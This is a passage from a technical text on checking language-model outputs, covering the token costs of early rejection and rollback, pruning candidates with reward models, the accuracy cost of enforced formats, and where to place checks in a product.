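Suppose every finished output is *L* tokens long, and each attempt fails with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts. If a validator checks only finished outputs, every attempt costs *L* tokens. A valid output takes 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, so the expected cost is

*L* / (1 − *p*).

Now suppose a checker stops each failed attempt when the violation becomes certain, after *d* tokens on average, and the model starts again from the prompt. The successful attempt still costs *L*. On average *p*/(1 − *p*) failed attempts come before it, at *d* tokens each, so the expected cost is

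*L* + *d* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *L* = 1,000, *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 400, checking at the end uses about 1,429 tokens and restarting at detection uses about 1,171, a saving of 18%. In general, the share saved is *p* × (1 − *d*/*L*), which cannot exceed the failure rate *p*.

Early rejection saves little if failures are rare or come late. Zhang's better-trained model produced invalid graphs about 3% of the time, and on one test set the typical first failure came 89% of the way through. With those figures, early rejection would save about 0.3% of the tokens.

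A slow checker can also cancel the saving. If the model pauses for each check, early checking is faster in the 1,000-token example only if the checks add less than 22% to the time per token. If the checker runs alongside the model but takes 2.5 times as long per token as the model, it reaches token 400 just as the model finishes token 1,000.

### Rolling back instead of restarting

The decoder can save more by returning to the last good unit. Suppose all failures happen in one 100-token unit that ends at token 400, and each new attempt at that unit also fails with probability 0.3. Each failure then wastes 100 tokens instead of 400, and the expected number of tokens generated falls to 1,043.

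The assumption about new attempts is weak because a rollback keeps the text before the unit, and that text may be what leads the model into the mistake. In this example, rollback takes less computation than restarting only if a retry succeeds more than 17.5% of the time. MeMoDecode's frequent retries on CLEVR used up most of its advantage over repeated sampling in this way.

For strict requirements, though, restarting may be unaffordable. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use an example in which a model picks each letter at random from a, b and c, and a valid output contains no c. With 20 letters, only one output in about 3,325 is valid. The table gives the expected number of tokens for both examples:

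| Method | 1,000-token output | 20-letter output |
|---|---|---|
| Check at the end | 1,429 | 66,505 |
| Restart at detection | 1,171 | 9,973 |
| Roll back to the last good unit | 1,043 | 30 |

Restarting has the advantage of producing valid outputs in the same proportions as checking at the end, because it discards the same attempts, only sooner. Rollback can change the proportions, as a mask can. In the paint example, returning from `dark blue` to `dark` and trying again always ends in `dark red`.

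### Dropping the weakest candidates

Best-of-*N* sampling with a reward model generates *N* complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. Most of the computation goes into responses that lose. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, introduced a way to stop many of them early:

1. The system starts far more responses than the processor's memory could hold at full length. This works at first because short responses take up little memory.
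2. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores every partial response.
3. The system stops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half, which frees memory for the rest.
4. It repeats this until the remaining responses are finished, then returns the one with the highest final score.

In one example, a user asks how to steal from a bank account. A response that begins with a refusal scores 2.92 early on and 8.19 when finished. One that begins by describing how hackers work scores −1.88 early on and −0.50 when finished. The early ranking matches the final one here, but the researchers note that it may not in other cases, since a response can continue unexpectedly and reward models normally learn from complete responses.

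This example used 1,000 responses, each scored after 256 tokens. Stopping every response whose score at that point was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still returned the winner. But nobody can set that threshold in advance, because it depends on knowing which response will win.

In tests, Speculative Rejection on one graphics processor reached scores that best-of-*N* needed 16 to 32 processors to reach in similar time. Part of this difference may be due to software, since the researchers built an efficient inference system for their own method but used a standard library function for best-of-*N*.

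GPT-4-Turbo also compared responses from Speculative Rejection and best-of-3,840 with those from best-of-120. With Llama-3-8B, Speculative Rejection won 73.6% of its comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 59.2%. With Mistral-7B, Speculative Rejection won 69.4% and best-of-3,840 won 76.1%.

### How much the opening reveals

In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to process reward models, which score each step of reasoning. Their system scores a step after its first *τ* tokens, keeps the best quarter of the candidates, and completes the step only for those. It then generates several continuations of each remaining candidate and repeats the process.

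They use a toy model to estimate how well an early score predicts a final one. Suppose each token adds an independent random amount with variance *σ*² to the score. The partial score *P* is the sum over the first *τ* tokens, and the final score *F* is the sum over all *L*. The two sums share only the first *τ* terms, so their covariance is *τσ*². Their variances are *τσ*² and *Lσ*². The correlation is therefore

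*ρ* = *τσ*² / √(*τσ*² × *Lσ*²) = √(*τ*/*L*).

A correlation of 0.9 thus requires 81% of the text. To see what a given correlation means for selection, suppose the scores are normally distributed and the system keeps the best 16 of 64 candidates. We can then calculate how often it drops the one that would have finished first:

| Share of text written | Correlation | Chance of dropping the eventual best |
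|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.25 | 54% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 29% |
| 61% | 0.78 | 5% |
| 81% | 0.90 | less than 1% |

Choosing at random would drop it 75% of the time. Losing the best candidate matters less if the runner-up is almost as good.

Cheshmi and colleagues measured the correlation between partial scores and the final score of one reasoning step, not of the whole answer. It was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. In the toy model, the correlation after 64 tokens is 0.9 for a 79-token step but only 0.25 for a 1,000-token answer.

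The opening can also be more or less informative about real scores than the toy model's formula implies. It is more informative when a poor choice of method in the first sentence affects everything after it, and less so when a slip in the last line ruins a sound argument.

The paper reports that early rejection used 1.4 to 9 times less computation with no loss of accuracy, but its detailed results are mixed. These are the results on SAT mathematics questions with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and *τ* = 64:

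| Model and number of candidates | Accuracy without early rejection | Accuracy with it | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 37.1% | 32.6% | 5.5 times |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 1.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 37.9% | 45.7% | 4.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 51.4% | 53.5% | 1.9 times |

Accuracy fell for Llama but rose for Qwen. The paper suggests that Qwen improved because dropping weak candidates let the search explore others.

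Cheshmi and colleagues also prove that the risk of dropping the best of *N* candidates is at most (*N* − 1) × exp(−Δ²/4*σ*²), where Δ is the gap between the best candidate's expected partial score and the next one's, and *σ* measures the noise. With 64 candidates, this limit falls below 1% only if the gap is at least about six times the noise. Answers from the same model to the same question will often have closer scores than that, in which case the limit gives little assurance.

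### Stopping long reasoning traces

Early rejection can save more when models reason at length before answering. A common method has a model write many reasoning traces for the same question, then takes a vote on the answer. In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) started 64 traces per question, scored them after 2,048 tokens and finished only the eight highest-scoring.

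If *N* candidates run for *τ* tokens and *k* of them continue to length *L*, they generate a total of *Nτ* + *k*(*L* − *τ*) tokens. On one benchmark, a small model's traces averaged about 12,200 tokens, so the formula predicts about 212,000 tokens per question instead of 782,000. Three of the four scoring methods used between 204,000 and 218,000. The fourth, a separate judge model, used 326,000.

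Dropping the same number of traces at random would save almost as much, so a score is useful only if the surviving traces are right more often than randomly chosen ones. The table shows the average accuracy of the surviving traces, in percent, for the model GPT-OSS-20B on four mathematics contests. The "All traces" figure is also the accuracy to expect from random selection.

| Contest | All traces | Text similarity | Separate judge | Model's own confidence | STOP |
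|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 77.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 75.4 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 66.3 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.3 | 52.9 |

STOP, the researchers' own method, is a small trained module that reads the model's internal state. It always beat random selection, while the other three methods did worse than random selection in 10 of 12 cases. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and these three methods did better with smaller models.

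STOP learned from 32 sampled continuations of each prefix, much as StreamGuard learned from 16. Training on a single continuation gave worse results, because one outcome is a noisy measure of a prefix's quality. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026), the researchers cut off the last 10% of the reasoning in finished traces and had the model continue from there several times. Many traces that had ended in a wrong answer had been on the way to a right one.

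Using fewer tokens doesn't always save time. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden States as Early Signals* that when a server ran 64 traces at once, the traces spent about 40% of their time waiting for memory. On a test of code understanding, DeepConf used 24% fewer tokens than finishing every trace but took 37% longer. It finishes 16 traces to set its threshold before starting the other 48.

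Liang and colleagues' system, STEP, instead drops the lowest-scoring trace whenever memory fills up, so no trace has to wait. On AIME 2025, it used more tokens than DeepConf, 1.13 million against 0.84 million per question, but finished in 675 seconds instead of 933.

A system can also stop a trace because the answer already seems settled. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, Zheng and Chen (2026) read a provisional answer from the model at intervals and stopped the reasoning once the model favoured one option strongly enough. This cut the average time by 34% on 768 multiple-choice questions.

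They then let the same traces run on to see whether cancelling them had made the answers worse. Of 369 cancelled traces, 25 had given a wrong answer, and further reasoning corrected only two of those. The model always chose its most likely next token, so each cancelled trace matched the beginning of its longer version exactly, and any difference in the answer came from stopping early rather than from chance.

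### Hard tasks and failing runs

When a system runs only one attempt at a time, a monitor has no other candidates to compare that attempt with, so it has to predict from the prefix alone whether the attempt will fail. If it wrongly predicts failure, the system discards a good attempt.

We can extend the earlier formula to include false alarms. Suppose the monitor stops a share *c* of the failing attempts and a share *f* of the good ones, in both cases after *d* tokens on average, and a final check catches the failures it misses. The expected cost of a valid output is then

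[*L* − (*L* − *d*)(*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)] / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

With the same *L*, *p* and *d* as before, a monitor that catches half the failures and never raises a false alarm reduces token use from 1,429 to 1,300. If it also stops 5% of the good attempts, token use is 1,337. Stopping 15.5% of them eliminates the saving, and stopping 25% raises token use to 1,533.

Published accuracy figures can make such monitors look better than they are. Researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random failing run a higher risk score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools. It gives the example of two programming tasks, one solved in nine of ten runs and the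 other in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs, but it can't distinguish successful from failing runs of the same task.

In one study, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to compute the usual score were between different tasks or models. When only runs of the same task by the same model were compared, early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. With a fixed token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Systems that choose among candidates for one prompt face the same difficulty, since all the candidates are attempts at the same task.

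Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, report better results for agents that repair software. They trained their monitor partly on pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and set its threshold so that it would stop about 5% of successful runs. It saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models. A model that solves two thirds of its tasks would still lose about three solutions in every hundred tasks, unless the system tries again.

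With a looser threshold, meant to stop 25% of successful runs, restarting from scratch raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new run could inspect and reuse the stopped run's code changes, the share rose to 71.8%. The stopped runs evidently contained useful work that an ordinary restart discards.

### Which outputs survive

Early selection changes what kind of output a system produces, because it favours answers that look good early. Suppose half the candidates state a method at once and half start by examining the problem, and both kinds are equally good when finished. If the direct answers pass each check 90% of the time and the others 60%, after three checks 73% of the direct answers remain but only 22% of the others.

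Cheshmi and colleagues saw signs of this with Qwen, which tends to explore before settling on a method. Many of its candidates looked weak after 32 to 64 tokens, although some would have reached the right answer.

Backtracking, where a model goes back on an earlier step, can also mislead a scorer. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined where it first occurs in reasoning traces. In one analysis of AIME 2024 problems, it typically first occurred after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. A rule that treated early backtracking as a sign of failure would therefore discard many correct traces. Wrong traces stood out because they were still backtracking near the end.

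Scoring each candidate several times reduces random error but doesn't remove bias. In *PAC-CF* (2026), a language model ranked possible next stops on a route through 50 cities. Averaging 16 scores instead of using one barely improved the rank of the correct city. When the system kept only the top four cities, it dropped the correct one 52% of the time in ordinary cases and 64% of the time when the correct city wasn't the nearest.

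Small biases also add up over a long output. In the example with three letters, suppose a scorer rates prefixes that end in "a" 10% too high. A decoder that follows these scores picks "a" about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A typical output of 1,000 letters then contains 524 "a"s, and only about one in 15 unbiased outputs would contain at least that many.

Rohatgi and colleagues address this with a decoder that sometimes deletes its last token, with a probability that depends on the scores. If the scores overrate a prefix, the decoder is more likely to enter it but also more likely to back out of it. They prove that, for a broad class of scoring errors, the distortion no longer grows with length.

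False alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do with harm classifiers, so *Doomed from the Start* (2026) sets the thresholds for all its checks together. In the best case, its system saved 60.2% of the computation while keeping 90% of the successful runs.

If developers use the surviving outputs to train a model, the model learns from the same biased selection. *TAILROLL* (2026) describes a system that cuts off unusually long traces during training. A stricter setting lowered the model's results, possibly because the model could still have learned from the discarded traces. On tasks with short steps, the system rarely found a trace to cut and saved at most 0.015% of the tokens.

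### Measuring the loss

Before using a stopping rule, a developer can replay it on finished outputs and count how often it would have been wrong. *Divergent Paths* (2026) did this for agents on two benchmarks. The rule would have stopped 45% of runs early on one benchmark and 37% on the other, saving 20% and 16% of the steps. Its early verdicts were right 84% and 90% of the time.

A developer can also test how far into a wrong answer a model can still recover. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cut wrong answers at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of their length, and generated 32 continuations from each point. The share of continuations that end correctly shows how much a system would lose by rejecting at that point.

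Once the rule is in use, ordinary records no longer show which candidates it rejected wrongly, because rejected candidates never finish. The remedy is to let a small share of them finish anyway. The system should choose these at random at the moment of rejection, keep the sampling settings the same, and judge the finished outputs with the final check instead of the early score.

Suppose a system rejects 10,000 candidates after 400 of 1,000 tokens but generates a random 2% of them to the end anyway. If 12 of these 200 are good, then an estimated 6% of all the rejected candidates, or about 600, would have been good, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 10%. Completing the 200 uses 120,000 tokens, while rejecting the others early saves almost 6 million.

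When the system returns only the best of several candidates, the developer should also count how often a rejected candidate would have beaten the winner, because the rule may reject many good candidates without changing the result. The developer can then compare the openings of the good rejected answers with those of the answers that were kept, to see whether the rule is discarding answers that start weakly but end well. If it is, the developer can move the first check later or keep more candidates at that check, and then repeat the measurement.

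## Checks that need the finished output

Besides catching what early checks miss, a final check has to do nearly all the work for some requirements. These are the main ones:

| Check | What is missing until the end | What a checker can settle earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling and linking | code that another file may still supply | syntax, and most types inside a finished function |
| Running tests | a program that can run | the results of a finished function that needs no unwritten code |
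| Checking a proof | the steps that finish it | whether each step so far is valid |
| Contradictions between distant passages | an explanation that may still come | clashes with a list of fixed facts, such as dates |
| Coverage of everything asked | the rest of the answer | which questions the answer has already dealt with |
| References to undefined names | a definition that may still come | references that nothing later could define |
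| Whether sources support the claims | often only the time to read the sources | each claim, once its sentence is finished |

Linking connects each function call in a program to the function's code, which may be in another file. If no file contains that code, linking fails. While the model can still add files, a call to a missing function is a pending obligation, like the reference to E2 in the incident report.

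A proof assistant such as Lean can check each step of a proof as the model writes it, but a series of valid steps may never complete the proof. Only the finished proof shows that nothing remains to be proved. The final check also has to confirm that the model hasn't used `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and that the theorem is the one the user asked for.

Source checks, in the last row, are different because they often don't depend on the rest of the text. Developers leave them until the end mainly because fetching and reading a source takes much longer than writing a sentence.

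### Questions that a finished program leaves open

Even with the complete output, a check may not be able to reach a verdict. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. To see why, suppose a program *H* could do this. We could then write a program *D* that reads the text of any program and runs *H* to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. *D* then runs forever if *H* outputs yes, and stops if *H* outputs no. Given its own text, *D* does the opposite of what *H* output, so *H* is wrong about *D*.

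In 1953, Henry Rice extended this result to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it ever returns a negative number.

Many individual programs are still easy to judge, and developers have several ways to deal with the rest. They can run tests, which cover only the inputs they try, or set a time limit, which rejects some programs that are merely slow. They can restrict the language, as in sLua. They can also have the model write a proof along with the program, and a checker can verify that proof even when no general method could have found the answer.

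### Requirements on several outputs

Suppose a bank's chatbot must not reveal who its customers are. It writes "I can't discuss that account" when asked about one person and "I can't find that account" when asked about another. The difference between the two answers shows which person is a customer, even though neither answer breaks the rule by itself.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary requirement is a set of valid outputs, and a checker can apply it to one output at a time. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all outputs the system can produce is one of those sets.

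To test the chatbot, a developer can ask the same question twice, changing only whether the person is a customer. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference between the two answers proves a violation, so the developer can stop at the first differing token. If the chatbot samples its answers, they will differ anyway, so the developer has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs. To reliably detect a difference between 60% and 40%, a standard test needs about 100 answers for each case. The length of an answer and the time it takes can also reveal whether the person is a customer.

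A checker can test some requirements on a set of outputs one output at a time if the system writes the outputs in order and stores them. For example, if no two exam papers may share a question, the checker can compare each new question with the earlier papers as soon as the model finishes that question.

### Code that builds but fails its tests

*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents recreate 58 complete software projects from descriptions. The original projects were in five languages and averaged about 2,500 lines. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced a project that built successfully 74.1% of the time. The projects that built passed 91.0% of their tests on average, but fewer than a third of them (22.4% of all 58) passed every test.

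Results are much worse for larger projects. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to translate 21 projects into another programming language and hid the tests so that the agents couldn't tailor their code to them. The translations built 95% to 100% of the time but passed only 30% to 48% of the tests, depending on the agent. The average pass rate fell from 91.3% on the three projects with fewer than 10,000 lines to 15.3% on the 11 with more than 50,000. The agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and stronger models have come out since.

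A message that all tests passed can also be misleading, because some tests may not have run. *CodeTeam* (2026) compared seven ways of organising language models to write whole projects, with 520 attempts each, and no attempt passed the full set of tests. But in 85 attempts by the paper's own system, every test that the test program collected passed. On average, the collected tests made up only 64% of the tests in the original project. A final check should therefore compare the number of tests that ran with the number expected.

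Small structured outputs can also fit their schema and still be wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into orders under a JSON schema. The best model got the meaning right 81.3% of the time, and two mid-sized ones only 31% and 36%. A schema can require a quantity to be a whole number, but it takes a separate check to determine whether that is the number the customer wanted.

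### Contradictions in long texts

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 prompts to ask models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another language model then picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted both sides of each contradiction. It found 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words for GPT-5, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.66 for the weakest model.

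Many of the conflicting passages were far apart. On average, a contradiction about geography was 31% of the story's length away from the original fact, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For confusions of narrative perspective, the average gap was only 4.7%, so a checker that compares nearby paragraphs could catch many of them early.

To test their checker, the researchers planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. It found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional novelists found 17%. If the checker does equally well on contradictions that models make by accident, the true contradiction rates are about 1.6 times the reported ones. It can't recognise deliberate contradictions, though, such as those that a surprise ending explains.

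Very long texts are harder to check in one reading. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a model judges a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it finds grows far more slowly than the story, because the model can't list them all, even with the full text available.

### Citations that don't support their claims

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*. Four of the agents give citations, and in their first drafts the sources supported 63% to 83% of the cited claims. The drafts scored between 39% and 80% on experts' lists of what a good report on each question should contain.

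A working link or a real paper is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real sources in answers to biomedical questions. One judge model rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second judge rated 10.6% as the wrong paper.

Results also depend heavily on the scoring method. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

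Sometimes the evidence exists but the citation doesn't point to it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation attached to a claim was the most common source of support, at 30% to 46%. Many other claims had support from a source cited elsewhere in the answer, or from a page the system found but never cited. For these claims, a repair program could correct the citation without changing the sentence.

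### Regenerating, repairing or returning the error

When a finished output fails a check, the program calling the model can generate a new output, replace the faulty part, or send the error back to the model and ask for a revision.

Generating a new output works well when failures are mostly due to chance. With a success rate of 22.4%, as in *PolyCodeEval*, independent attempts would succeed after four or five tries on average. But a model will fail every time on a project that is too hard for it. In *CodeTeam*, each way of organising the models had five attempts at each of 104 projects, and no attempt succeeded. Restarting also discards any correct work. Wang and colleagues' software agents solved more tasks when a new run could reuse the stopped run's code.

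Returning the error works well if the checker can identify exactly what is wrong, as the JSON validator did in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*. Without such a validator, the model may have to find its own mistakes. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examined 38 claims by models that a supplied paper closely matched a research question. Of these, 26 were wrong. When the models rechecked their claims, they rejected 21 of the wrong ones but also 3 of the 12 correct ones. This raised the share of correct claims from 32% to 64%, though the sample was very small.

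A revision can damage parts of the output that were already right. Chen and colleagues asked each of five research agents to add one missing item to its report. The agents did so about 92% of the time, but 31% of the items already covered got worse or disappeared. If every damaged item were lost completely, revising a report with more than three covered items would do more harm than good on average. The actual loss was smaller because some items were only partly lost and revisions sometimes added other items, but overall coverage still fell for four of the five agents.

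Citations often got worse too. When the researchers told Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research only to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the new versions had no citations. Later revisions also undid earlier ones. After three rounds of requests, Sonar's reports met only 66% of all the requests made.

The researchers tried two remedies. One turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. These are the results on 75 questions, with changes in percentage points:

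| Agent and method | Coverage | Cited claims supported | Covered items damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, feedback only | −3.7 | −22.2 | 29.6% |
| With an editing plan | +2.2 | −26.3 | 16.1% |
| With a separate reviser | +5.1 | −30.4 | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu, feedback only | +0.6 | −4.1 | 25.6% |
| With an editing plan | +3.4 | +1.3 | 14.1% |
| With a separate reviser | +5.8 | −8.4 | 9.5% |

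Both remedies prevented much of the damage to content, but the separate reviser made citations worse for both agents. A system that reran only the failed coverage check would record an improvement and miss the worse citations. Chen and colleagues also found that agents did less damage per revision when they received several requests together, so it is better to collect all the errors before asking for a revision.

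Coding agents break less, but still enough to matter. In *WideSWE* (2026), between 92.8% and 98.8% of previously passing tests still passed after agents made changes across several code repositories. Even at the best rate, a project with 200 such tests would have two or three new failures on average.

The safest policy is to rerun every check after a repair. If that takes too much time or compute, the surrounding program can let the model rewrite only one section or function and keep the rest unchanged. Then only the checks that depend on the changed part have to run again. In Lean, a new proof of a lemma can't invalidate the theorems that use it, as long as the lemma's statement stays the same. A function rewritten with the same name and types won't cause type errors in the code that calls it, but it may return different results, so the tests have to run again.

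### Changing the format to allow earlier checks

A designer can reduce the number of checks left for the end by changing what the model writes, or in what order. If definitions must come before use, a missing definition is certain at the reference. Another option for the incident report is to list all the identifiers first:

```
{"ids": ["E1", "E2", "close"],
 "entries": [ ... ]}
```

The mask can then block a reference to any other identifier as soon as the model starts to write it. The model also has to write an entry for each identifier on the list before `entries` closes. But it has to choose its entries before describing them. If it turns out halfway through that the report needs an E3, the model can't add one and may combine two actions in one entry.

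The surrounding program can itself list the items an answer must cover. If a user asks five questions, the output format can have a required field for each, so the model can't skip any. A reader or classifier still has to judge whether each field answers its question.

In a second test in *PolyCodeEval*, Yang and colleagues gave the agents a skeleton of each project, with its files and public interfaces but without the code inside. The share of Claude Code's projects that passed every test rose from 22.4% to 31.0%, but the share that built fell from 74.1% to 62.1%. Code written for a fixed skeleton has to fit all of its interfaces, and one mismatch can stop the project from building. Claude Code also used 40% more tokens. The skeletons came from working projects, so a plan that a model writes for itself would probably help less.

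Long texts can be divided into sections that the system checks and finishes one at a time. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* describes a system that fixes an outline and then writes one chapter at a time. After each chapter, the model updates a record of the story so far, which it uses with the outline to write the next chapter. It can also search earlier chapters and correct errors. *ConWriter* (2026), which also keeps a record of the story, reduced contradictions more consistently than writing the story directly. Such a record makes each check much shorter, but if it leaves out a fact, the system may fail to detect a later chapter that contradicts that fact.

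Sometimes changing the input is enough to prevent errors. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) had models arrange up to 96 records in nested JSON. Two of the larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, sometimes left out whole records or put them in the wrong place. Sorting the records before giving them to the models eliminated these errors. Having the models write each record's full path instead raised one model's score from 56 to 62 correct outputs out of 72, but lowered the other's from 60 to 53.

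### What a format costs in accuracy

A format that is easier to check may lead to worse answers. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on mathematics, science and logic questions. For six open models that answered without a separate reasoning phase, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format without a mask.

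In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found a much larger loss for the same Haiku model. On 100 hard mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 88.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 52.5% with JSON. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues required only the reasoning and the answer, while Fan's format had separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach, verified steps and the answer. Haiku often ran out of tokens before it finished. When Fan asked for the same information in prose, accuracy was 80.7%. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well with and without JSON.

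Running out of tokens doesn't explain every loss. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in Fan's test even with a limit high enough for every answer to finish. On harder contest problems, Claude Opus 4.7 also fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or seven problems out of 133.

The worst results came when the model could not reason before answering. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply with a function call, the model wrote only the arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gives the same explanation for losses in earlier studies, where JSON formats could force a model to fill in the answer before it had finished reasoning. A designer who moves a total, a summary or a list of identifiers to the front of the output to allow earlier checks may cause the same problem.

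Researchers disagree about how much harm the mask does. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that masking can't lower the probability of a correct answer if the mask permits that answer and the reasoning before it is the same with or without the mask. Masking divides the answer's probability by the share of the model's probability that the mask allows at each step, and that share is never larger than 1. In an experiment that kept the reasoning fixed, masking the answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for six models.

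This is consistent with the paint shop example. The mask left the probability of `light red` unchanged there, while discarding invalid outputs and trying again more than doubled it. A mask can therefore be better than a single free attempt but worse than repeated free attempts.

The mask's measured benefit also depends on how answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it in the required format, which favours the mask. Lee and colleagues accepted correct answers even from malformed outputs, so using the mask to prevent them did little to raise the score.

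The proof also doesn't cover masks that change the reasoning, and results for complete outputs vary by model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for JSON without enforcing it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Before enforcing a format, it helps to compare the intended model's accuracy with and without the mask.

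### Constraining only the final part

The simplest way to avoid most of this loss is to let the model reason freely and apply the format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had models answer in ordinary text and then convert the answer to the required format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy over writing the formatted answer directly in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model think before writing a single formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but lowered it in 11.

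A decoder can also switch the mask on partway through an output. *CRANE* (2025) applies a grammar only between special delimiters, so the model can alternate between free reasoning and formal expressions. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) starts the mask when the model writes a chosen trigger token. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% with this method and 48.9% when the mask also covered the reasoning. Having a larger model convert the free answer gave 74.7%. Gemma 2 9B gained much less, rising from 84.2% to 86.9%.

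The researchers used the end-of-output token as the only trigger for the mask. When the model is about to end its output, the decoder has it write the structured answer first. They did not use JSON's opening curly bracket as a trigger because a model may write one in the middle of its reasoning, and the mask would then cut the reasoning short.

Models with a separate reasoning phase usually write a marker when they finish it, and the mask can start there. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes two ways this can fail. If the model skips the reasoning phase, it never writes the marker, and the whole answer is unconstrained. For models that may do this, the paper's decoder lets the first token either open the reasoning phase or begin a constrained answer. The model can also use up its tokens while still reasoning, which leaves the answer empty. A decoder can prevent this by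 reserving enough tokens for the shortest valid answer and ending the reasoning when only those remain, although the model may then have to answer before it has solved the problem.

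## Where to place each check, and what it costs in waiting time

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer is 1,500 tokens long. If a product checks the answer only when it is finished, the user waits 30 seconds to see any text. If the product shows the text as the model writes it, the user can start reading at once but may read something that a check later rejects. Developers have several options between these two, and they can choose a different one for each requirement.

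### Five positions for a check

| Position | What a checker can settle there | Delay it adds | What the user gets when text fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside sampling | whether a valid completion is still possible, for rules that a program can test in a few milliseconds | the time to compute each mask | different text, with no sign that anything happened |
| Beside the model, after every token | whether the text so far looks harmful | none | an answer that breaks off, with the bad text already on the screen |
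| After each sentence or block, before release | whether a finished sentence, name or claim is acceptable | the time to write and check that unit | an answer that stops after the last approved unit |
| On the complete output, before release | anything that depends on the whole text, including tests that run it | the time to write and check everything | a longer wait while the program repairs or replaces the output |
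| After release | anything, including checks that take hours or compare many outputs | none | a correction, perhaps after acting on the mistake |

At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, so a mask that takes 1 millisecond per token adds 5%, or 1.5 seconds over the whole answer.

The effect of a checker's mistake also depends on where the check runs. If a check inside sampling wrongly rejects something, the answer changes without anyone noticing. If a check after every token or sentence does so, the user sees a good answer cut off. If a check on the complete output does so, the model has to try again, which may take 30 seconds. Missing a violation does less harm in an early check, because a later one may still catch it before release.

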